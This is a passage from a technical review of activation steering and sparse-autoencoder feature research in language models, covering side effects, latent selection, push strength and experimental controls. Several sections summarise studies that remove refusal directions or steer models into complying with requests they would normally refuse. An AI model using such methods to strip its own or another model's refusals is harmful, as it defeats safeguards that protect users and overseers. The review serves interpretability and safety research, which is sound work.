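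Another adjustment gives a stricter test. It makes each trait's direction perpendicular to those of the traits before it, leaving the first unchanged except possibly in sign. One of the resulting directions in Llama was the exact reverse of the original, so it must have been the first. It probably belonged to conscientiousness or extraversion, the only traits for which steering worked backwards. If so, the adjusted openness direction was perpendicular to the original direction of one of these traits, yet steering along it still raised both by more than 2 points. Removing the overlap with that trait's steering direction therefore did not stop openness steering from changing the trait. This would be expected if the model reads the trait along a different direction from the one used to steer it, or if a later mechanism links the traits.

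The adjustments also made steered answers less fluent than those in the group's earlier work, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). Strictly perpendicular directions lost much of their effect on the intended traits in that work, but not in the newer experiment.

*PERSONA* (2026), by contrast, reports little interference between traits. Across several layers, the trait directions were nearly perpendicular, and steering one trait had a large effect on that trait and negligible effects on others. Differences in how the directions are estimated may explain part of the disagreement. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for different traits line up if they follow the greatest variation in the activations, but overlap little if they are fitted to trait scores by regression. Overlap between trait directions can therefore come from the estimation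 method rather than from how the model stores the traits.

### Removing the directions for refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, removed directions instead of adding them. Their main experiment covered five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, sexual, deceptive, copyright-infringing and policy-violating. For each request, they subtracted the activations under an instruction to refuse from those under an instruction to comply, or the reverse. They found the two directions along which these differences varied most and removed both from the activations. They then measured how much this changed the log-probability of "refuse" minus that of "comply" for every kind of request.

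Two directions span a plane, so overlap here is a property of two planes. If the columns of $B_i$ and $B_j$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span them, the overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert B_i^{\top} B_j \rVert_F^2$$

which is half the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors. It runs from 0 for perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
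|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap between kinds of request | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Effect on the same kind of request | 4.06 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
| Mean effect on the other kinds | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Effect of removing a random plane | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Correlation between overlap and side effect | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Side effects were almost as large as the intended effects, and overlap predicted their size only weakly. Some were also one-sided. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the planes for harmful or sexual requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones.

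The outcome in every case is the choice between refusing and complying, so these are hardly side effects on unrelated behaviours. Sharma and colleagues took the two directions most closely tied to this choice out of the planes before measuring overlap, but left them in for the intervention. Removing any of the five planes therefore probably weakens the same decision. Consistent with this, effects tended to be larger for planes closer to the decision directions, although an analysis of larger models found the opposite in some of them.

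The correlations also fall to 0.02, 0.10 and −0.04 when four decision directions are removed instead of two. The researchers chose two partly because this gave stronger correlations. The random planes are a weak control, as random directions were in concept erasure, because in Llama such a plane contains on average only 0.05 percent of the activations' squared length.

### Side effects across safety benchmarks

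The widest range of outcomes comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusals, hallucinations or bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. They summarise the side effects as the root-mean-square change in score over the datasets outside the target:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

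Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as a loss. Steering against refusal often impaired judgements of everyday morality, by up to 26 percent. Scores for social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by up to 76 percent. Excessive steering strength is a less likely cause, because the researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions.

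Morality and refusal are related, so it is not surprising that steering one damages the other. The political results are harder to explain this way. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political opinions by as much as 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. Opposite shifts in different models fit chance overlaps between directions better than a real relation between hallucination and politics. But the examples used to estimate the directions could also have contained political content that each model represented differently. Siu and colleagues call their analysis purely descriptive and make no claim about the cause. Comparing steering directions estimated from several separate sets of examples within one model would show whether the political shift comes from the model or from the examples.

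## How much better feature choice reduces side effects

A side effect may come from steering along the wrong direction. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing how they choose the direction. Better choices improved steering considerably in several experiments, so some of the earlier failures were avoidable. Those failures could still have involved crosstalk, since crosstalk can be avoidable too. Most of the scores in these experiments also measure fluency and instruction following rather than effects on unrelated concepts.

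### How a choice goes wrong

A latent's label may not fully describe what the latent does. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months. When the researchers steered with its decoder direction, the model wrote the digits of years. A closer look showed that the latent was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Someone who relied on the label "months" would count the years as a side effect, although producing them is probably the latent's normal function.

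*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a less obvious case in Gemma-2-2B-it, involving a latent labeled as disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. Steering against the latent reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 percent, as the label suggests. But the model also spoke mostly as "we" in all 36 steered answers, compared with 6 percent of the unsteered ones, and most of the text remained fluent. The label gives no reason to expect this change, and the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from a relation between the two ways of speaking, an impure latent or overlap.

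SAE training can also produce latents that don't match the model's features. If it splits one feature among several latents, steering with any one of them covers only part of the concept, so the experimenter has to steer more strongly. A dictionary with too few latents may merge features that usually occur together, and steering with the merged latent then changes both. Both problems can arise even if the model's feature directions are perpendicular, as can the absorption of first-letter information by the latent for "short".

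A single latent can miss much of what the whole dictionary contains. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structures. The best single latent for detecting strands, a local shape in protein chains, had an F1 score of 0.51. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.82. A probe that used all the latents together reached about 97 percent of the ordinary probe's score on such shapes, so the SAE had kept most of the information but spread it over many latents. When steering, pushing along the probe for coils, another local shape, changed how much coil the model produced, while pushing along the best coil latent did not.

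### Relabelled latents on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), compares methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent English ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with a zero in any category scores zero overall. The average score was 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for difference-of-means directions and 0.165 for SAE latents. The latents scored lowest even though, as *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the benchmark takes its 500 concepts from an SAE.

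Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the latents' labels, which a language model had written, are largely to blame. They made new labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active predicted whether the post had the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 pairs with the most accurate predictions.

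In Gemma-2-9B, the new pairs from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better. LoRA can score higher than that reference, since *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports 0.914 for it on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the same method, so the improvement may depend on the model or on its SAEs.

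Better labels don't account for the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all of them. Their concepts were also different and probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. In a comparison that better isolates the choice of latents, they used the original public labels for both the selected latents and a random sample, and the selected latents still steered better. This held even when they skipped the selection step based on the latents' effect on the output. However, the selected latents all represent topics with at least 50 posts, and common topics may be easier for a model to write about.

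The score can miss side effects, as one published example shows. The prompt asked for names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. Under steering towards dinosaurs, the model suggested names such as "Dino Academy" for a dinosaur-themed channel. The intended concept had displaced the subject of the request, but the score hardly reflected this. The judge gave full marks for following the instruction, and the answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Steering that also introduced an unrelated topic could go unnoticed in the same way, because AxBench doesn't rate unintended concepts.

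### Choosing latents by their effects

Many rules for selecting latents use only the latents' activity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) lists four common ones. They choose latents by the difference in average activity between two sets of texts, the difference in how often the latents are active, both differences together, or the statistical dependence between the latents' activity and the model's behaviour. All four can select a latent that detects a behaviour without causing it.

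In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad and colleagues (2025) give each latent two scores, one for how well it captures patterns in the input and one for whether it has an understandable effect on the output. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, they found that the same latent rarely scores high on both. This would explain why labels based on activating texts are poor guides to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used Arad and colleagues' output score to discard latents, but it improved their results only modestly.

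Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's score for 100 latents per SAE. Interpretability and steering had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. Among those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

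Next, Wang and colleagues chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the $k$ highest probabilities, they computed

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the push, and favoured latents with the largest change in either direction. They report that steering scores were 53 percent higher on average than when they chose latents by the output score. Among the latents chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

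This improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because they tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best. The criterion also favours latents with large effects, whether or not those effects are specific. A latent that strongly promotes two unrelated concepts could rank above one that promotes only the intended concept. The ratings for fluency and instruction following would exclude the most disruptive latents, but might not exclude a latent that promotes two concepts.

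### Aiming at an effect directly

Chalnev and colleagues went further and constructed new steering directions from measured effects. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 decoder directions from a large SAE and let it write short texts. They then ran the unsteered model and a smaller SAE on these texts and recorded how much the average activity of each of the 16,384 latents had changed. From these records they fitted a linear map that predicts the changes $\hat{y}$ from a steering vector $x$:

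$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

The vector $b$ captures changes that steering tends to cause whichever direction the experimenter uses. To promote latent $j$, they steered along

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

scaled to length one, where $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for that latent. The first term is the direction that most increases the predicted activity of latent $j$, and the second counteracts the common changes. This doesn't hold the other latents still. If the columns for two latents are similar, a push that raises one will generally raise the other as well.

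They tested the method on nine topics by having the steered model continue the words "I think". A language model rated how well each text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two average ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's score at its best steering strength.

| Topic | Difference of means | SAE latent | Targeted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
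| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Average of all nine | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |

Targeted directions had the highest score on seven of the nine topics. The large difference for London doesn't account for the result, because the averages without that topic are still 0.238, 0.144 and 0.338. In Gemma-2-9B, targeted directions were again better on average, although difference-of-means directions did better on some topics.

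It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reducing side effects. The other two methods didn't produce mentions of London even at high strengths, so for that topic the improvement is mostly in the intended effect. A direction that promotes the target more efficiently can also be used at a lower strength, which reduces every kind of damage, including crosstalk. Chalnev and colleagues measured the changes in thousands of latents to build their map, so the same procedure could be used to compare the side effects of the three methods at an equal intended effect.

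### Why an avoidable side effect can still be crosstalk

A better direction can avoid crosstalk without changing the overlap that causes it. In the earlier example, two features have write directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Later layers read the second along its own write direction and the first along $(1, -0.75)$. The table shows how two pushes of length one change the readouts.

| Push | First feature | Second feature |
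|---|---|---|
| Along $(1, 0)$, the first feature's write direction | +1 | +0.6 |
| Along $(0.8, -0.6)$ | +1.25 | 0 |

The second push has a stronger intended effect and no side effect, but the overlap between the two features is still 0.6. An experimenter who switched to it might conclude that the original direction was a bad estimate of the feature, even though it was exactly right. When there are more features than dimensions, every direction affects some other feature, but an experimenter can choose one that doesn't affect the features being measured.

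Selection may also favour latents whose directions overlap less with others. If crosstalk makes answers less fluent or less relevant, selecting for fluency and instruction following will tend to exclude latents in crowded parts of the dictionary, and the resulting improvement would be evidence for crosstalk. But selecting for large effects at a fixed strength may favour more crowded latents, since Khan and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions generally needed a smaller push to increase refusals. Comparing the crowding of selected and rejected latents would show which happens. A stricter test would match the two groups for crowding and for the size of the intended effect, then measure changes in unrelated concepts.

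*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* comes closer to this design, since it swaps one set of latents for others, keeps the size of the push the same, and measures the damage on unrelated tasks. The original set is three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, with labels for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Their decoder directions overlap little, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Suppressing any one latent left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the experimenters suppressed all three with the same coefficient, some texts kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

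For comparison, they formed five other sets of three latents that were active on everyday texts and had no special connection with philosophy. They matched these sets to the original in the length of the combined push and kept the overlaps within each set small. The codes appeared in 7 of the 72 texts from the original set and in none of the 360 from the other sets, so the choice of latents affects the kind of damage that occurs.

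The other sets may not have had fewer side effects. Between 8 and 54 percent of their texts were too short or repeated words or characters many times in a row, compared with 4 percent for the original set. The detector for codes also looks for patterns such as "Vc. 100+", which the original set produced, so it could easily miss other kinds of nonsense. Overlap among the three original latents is too small to explain the damage, but the experiment didn't measure how much each set overlaps with the features needed for recipes.

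### A latent's effect can change with the context

Choosing latents by their effects works best if those effects are the same on new prompts, but they often aren't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. One of its measures is the average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts, which is close to 1 if removing the latent always shifts the scores in the same direction.

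The researchers first studied latents that help the model name the country in which a city lies. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 such latents had enough data to analyze. Only 25, or 0.2 percent, had effects that consistently followed a single direction. Depending on the type of SAE, 14 to 36 percent had effects that varied in some simpler pattern, usually along several directions. More than half fit none of the patterns they tested for.

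Consistent effects were also rare for latents used in copying words, looking up labels, applying invented rules and translating. Of 239 latents selected for these tasks, three had a single direction. This makes sense, because a latent that helps to copy a word has to promote a different word in each text. In the label task, removing nine of the latents together still reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 94 percent on average. Matching for activity makes this a better control than the random latents in the experiments on gender bias. The experiment shows that the latents are important for the intended task, but it doesn't measure damage elsewhere.

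These results also limit what the simple formula for crosstalk can predict. Removing a latent changes the activations only along its decoder direction, so if the later layers were linear, the next-token scores would also always change along a single direction, including any changes caused by overlap. The scores rarely change this way, so the later layers must respond differently in different contexts. This is compatible with crosstalk, since a leak may cross another feature's threshold in one text but not in another. A latent with no side effects on the prompts used for selection may therefore have some on other prompts.

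Hoang and colleagues measured the effects at only one position in each text, and their categories depend on thresholds they chose. But Duan's low stability scores for the same model are consistent with their findings.

### Matching latents from another training run

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effects of removing a latent come from the model rather than from the particular SAE. Li compared SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, so any difference between them must come from the dictionaries. The experiments used two image-processing models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed. Li paired each latent with one from another SAE so that the paired decoder directions were as similar as possible overall, and then removed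 the two latents separately.

If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output after removing the first latent and $\delta'$ the change after removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images that were not used in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass with all four other SAEs |
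|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, so the test is hard to pass by accident. Dictionary size also seems to matter. In an earlier run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, 41 percent of the pairs passed, compared with 70 percent for dictionaries half that size.

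Similar directions were not enough for a pair to pass. Two latents can write along the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. At the layer where Li removed the latents, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the latents' activity across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activity. With equal activity ($r = 1$), a direction similarity of 0.96 and an activity similarity of 0.7 give an error of 0.66, which is far too high to pass. This error at the edited layer correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99 percent of pairs.

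Feature splitting doesn't explain most of the failures. If the second SAE had divided a feature among several latents, removing a suitable combination of them should have the same effect as removing the original latent. Li fitted weighted combinations of all the latents in the second SAE, but the number of successes rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 of 2,560 in DINOv2's sixth layer. So for many latents, at least part of the effect depends on the SAE's training run, and a side effect seen with only one SAE is weak evidence about the model's own features.

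The share of pairs that fail does not measure how many side effects come from the dictionary. Li compared the whole change in the output, so a pair might fail because the intended effects differ. A pair can also pass even if the difference between the two changes is half as large as the first change, so the side effects could still be quite different. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and those for the sixth layer of DINOv2 had about 552 latents active at once. Larger training sets and sparser dictionaries might give more consistent results.

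An effect that recurs across dictionaries may have a cause other than crosstalk. SAE training can reward absorption, so separate runs may absorb the same information, and removing the latent may then cause the same damage in each. Real relations between concepts should also produce recurring effects. Separately testing the intended effect and features with no known relation to it would show which side effects persist across dictionaries.

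## How much depends on the strength of the push

Even a well-chosen direction can do damage if the push along it is too strong. Crosstalk should grow in proportion to the push, even when the push is weak. Range damage, which comes from moving the activations outside their normal range, should be small at first, then accelerate as the push gets stronger and affect unrelated abilities together. In practice, thresholds in later layers make this difference less clear.

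### How leaks and range damage grow

Simple geometry gives one kind of range damage. Transformers rescale the activations to a roughly fixed length before each layer reads them. If the activations have length $R$ and an experimenter adds a push of strength $a$ perpendicular to them, the new length is $\sqrt{R^2 + a^2}$. Rescaling then shrinks everything that was there before by the factor

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2 + a^2}}$$

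Every feature loses the same share, even if no two directions overlap. If a hundred active features each have value 1 and their directions are nearly perpendicular, $R$ is about 10. The table compares this loss with the leak into an unrelated feature at an overlap of 0.021, the typical random overlap in Gemma-2-2B.

| Strength of the push | Leak, before rescaling | Share that every other feature loses |
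|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.63 | 68% |

Doubling a small push doubles the leak but quadruples the loss. For a feature with value 1, the leak and the loss are about equal at a push of 5. Reversing the push reverses the leak and leaves the loss unchanged, but this difference shows up only in measurements that can move either way, such as the readout of one feature. Exam accuracy may fall whichever way a feature moves, so either the leak or the loss could explain the drop on both sides of the safe range in Anthropic's study of bias latents.

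An extremely strong push may stop later layers from processing the text. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which some models' layers did little more than add a constant vector to activations with very large norms. This may be why Claude 3 Sonnet repeated one token endlessly when a latent was pushed to a hundred times its natural maximum.

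Thresholds can make a leak look like range damage. With the earlier threshold of 0.3 and 16,384 absent features with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a push of 3 would almost certainly activate none of them, a push of 5 would activate about 33, and a push of 10 about 1,200. Overlap alone would cause this damage, but it would appear only at stronger pushes, accelerate as the push grew, and involve unrelated features. Measuring features that are already present in the input avoids this problem.

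### Removing objects from generated images

In the image-generator study mentioned earlier, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of latents separately from the push. They used four SAE-based methods to remove objects such as horses from images made by two versions of Stable Diffusion. These generators keep a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. The usual procedure finds the patches where the object's latents are unusually active and pushes strongly against those latents. For horses, weak pushes left the animal in the picture and strong ones caused obvious flaws.

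The alternative procedure uses the latents only to locate the object. Cassano and colleagues replaced the activations of each patch that the latents marked, and of its immediate neighbours, with those of a random unmarked patch from the same image, so later layers received only vectors that the generator itself had produced. The artifact rates below come from a vision-language model, and the rate for the unmodified generators was 1 or 2 percent.

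| Method | Activations outside the normal range of lengths | Artifacts: push | Artifacts: replacement | Object removed: push | Object removed: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

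The first column of figures shows each method at its median strength. The artifact rates probably understate the difference between the procedures. On a sample of 150 images, human judges found artifacts in 90.7 percent of the images from SAEmnesia's push and 10.0 percent of those from replacement, while the vision-language model detected them in 39.5 and 14.0 percent.

Both procedures use the same latents, so a poor choice of latents can't explain the difference. If the latents had responded to the wrong thing, replacement would have left the object in place or spoiled other parts of the image. Instead it removed objects about as well as the push did, and better with G-SAE. It also preserved artistic style better. A classifier recognised the style in 87 percent of SAeUron's images, compared with 74 percent for the push. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) supports the same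 conclusion. It used labelled examples to tie each concept to a single latent, yet pushing against these latents still spoiled about half the images. *SAeUron* (2025) had argued that sparse latents limit how much removing one concept affects the others. That may be true of what the latents detect, but a strong push along their directions still isn't safe.

The experiment doesn't separate range damage from crosstalk, because replacement avoids both. Replacement uses the latents' read directions to find the object but never uses their write directions. If a write direction overlapped with features for texture or colour, the push would therefore cause artifacts and replacement would not, just as with range damage. The lengths don't separate the two explanations either, since G-SAE moved nearly all activations outside their normal range but had the lowest artifact rate of the four pushes.

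### Keeping the length fixed

A more direct test is to steer without changing the length of the activations. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, did this with a method that also tries to protect other features. Let $h$ be the original activations and $d$ the target direction, both scaled to length one. The method looks for new activations $x$ that minimise

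$$(x - h)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (x - h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1,\;\; d \cdot x = \alpha$$

The constraints fix the length of the push and how much of the target direction it contains. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $h h^{\top}$ over ordinary text, so the quantity is larger for pushes along directions in which ordinary activations are large. If $\Sigma$ were instead the average of $f f^{\top}$ over all the other features' directions $f$, the quantity would be the expected squared change in those features' readouts. A real model's features are unknown, so ordinary activations serve as a substitute.

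Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, and measured general ability on six short benchmarks. At the same success rate, their method gave up to 20 percent higher accuracy than simple vector addition, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage measure correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weak evidence that the measure captures the cause of the lost accuracy, because the data points came from different steering strengths, and almost anything that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy.

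Slerp rotates the activations straight towards the target direction, keeping their length but including no step to protect other features. Averaged over all strengths, its accuracy was within 0.33 percentage points of the new method's in every model, and its success rate was within about 2 points. Most of the improvement over vector addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed, which suggests that range damage is the main cause of the lost accuracy. A longer activation vector also makes the outputs of later layers relatively smaller, which would leave those layers less able to correct the vector.

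The near-tie doesn't rule out crosstalk that affects many features slightly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if all other features are nearly perpendicular to the target, Slerp minimises the worst possible change to any of them, so a more elaborate method can't reduce that change further. But any such crosstalk did little harm to benchmark scores once the length was fixed.

### Small pushes that later layers absorb

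Later layers barely respond to some small pushes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far activations near the end of the model moved. These later activations hardly moved at small angles but moved much more beyond some angle. Researchers call the range with little movement an activation plateau.

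Plateaus could be a defence against interference. A network that computes with overlapping features needs to respond to real features while ignoring small amounts of many others, so it should be more sensitive to a single feature direction than to a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with pairs of directions. If each direction alone leaves the plateau at a push of 1, they assume that a mixture with components $x$ and $y$ leaves it when

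$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

At $p = 2$, only the total length of the push matters. At higher $p$, a push along a mixture of two directions must be longer than a push along either direction alone. The table gives the average $p$ in Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Average $p$ |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means directions for concepts | 2.42 |
| Decoder directions of frequently active latents | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
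| Average differences between random texts | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for concept directions also held in five other models. The effect is small, since at $p = 2.42$ an even mixture needs a push only about 6 percent longer. It may be stronger for the model's true features, because in a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus might reflect a general robustness to disturbance instead of error correction.

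If later layers do correct interference, this is another reason, besides thresholds, why crosstalk might appear only at high strengths.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the same robustness in terms of basins, regions in which later layers pull nearby activations closer together. In their account, steering moves an activation from one basin to another. To test this, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and counted how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese. On web text, the best fixed strength produced a Chinese token 74.8 percent of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9 percent.

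Because the right strength differs between tokens, averaging can turn sudden jumps into a smooth line. For example, if texts respond suddenly at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average effect rises in a straight line, even though no single text responds in proportion to the push. The study of 67 behaviours averaged its results over 96 prompts, so its straight-line fits are compatible with either sudden jumps or a leak proportional to the push.

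### Returning to the question while steered

The effects of steering can also fade during an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated latent at every generated token. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote off-topic text, then a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and then a better answer, even though the steering continued. This happened in 3.8 percent of its responses and in fewer than 1 percent of the smaller models' responses. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

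Successful restarts were most common at intermediate strengths. Weaker pushes had little effect on the answers, while stronger ones made the text repetitive. A judge who scores only the final attempt would therefore underestimate steering's effect most at intermediate strengths.

A restart is a side effect, but crosstalk probably does not cause it. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. The on-topic text after a restart explained only about half of the later improvement. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero made restarts 25 percent less common, while ablating random latents did not reduce them. This suggests that a mechanism in the model contributes to the recovery.

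### Controls for a strength sweep

A sweep should compare directions at the same push length, measured relative to the activations. For a direction $u$ of length one, the activations become

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, u$$

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this control to test whether models can report where in a text an experimenter has injected a concept. With random directions of the same length, Qwen identified the right place in 0.84 percent of trials, Llama in 6.71 percent and Gemma in none. All three did far better with real concepts, so the size of the push alone didn't produce the reports.

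Random directions can still change what a model writes. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths typical of real latents, and 72, 60 and 40 percent of them, respectively, had visible effects. None produced the assistant-like behaviour that some latents did, so the kind of change was more informative than whether the text changed at all. The choice of random directions also matters. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, report that errors in SAE reconstructions no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with a more realistic random baseline.

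Activations with a normal length can still be abnormal in other ways. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. At some layers, they could still tell the two apart almost perfectly by measuring how much each activation's length changed over the next few layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly reports that activations assembled from latents lack the plateaus that surround real ones.

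Crosstalk also requires unrelated targets, some with high overlap and some with low, and a separate score for fluency. Once the text becomes incoherent, nearly every other score falls with it, and a general decline like AxBench's drop in instruction following can't identify which features changed. Crosstalk would be more plausible if the high-overlap targets began to change while the text was still fluent and the low-overlap targets had hardly moved. Pushing both ways would help to separate the causes. If $y(a)$ is the readout of a target that is present in the input, then

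$$\frac{y(a) - y(-a)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{y(a) + y(-a)}{2} - y(0)$$

give the part of the change that reverses with the push and the part that doesn't. A linear leak contributes only to the former, and the loss from rescaling mainly to the latter. An impure steering direction would also produce a change that reverses, so this test can rule out range damage as the main cause but can't establish crosstalk.
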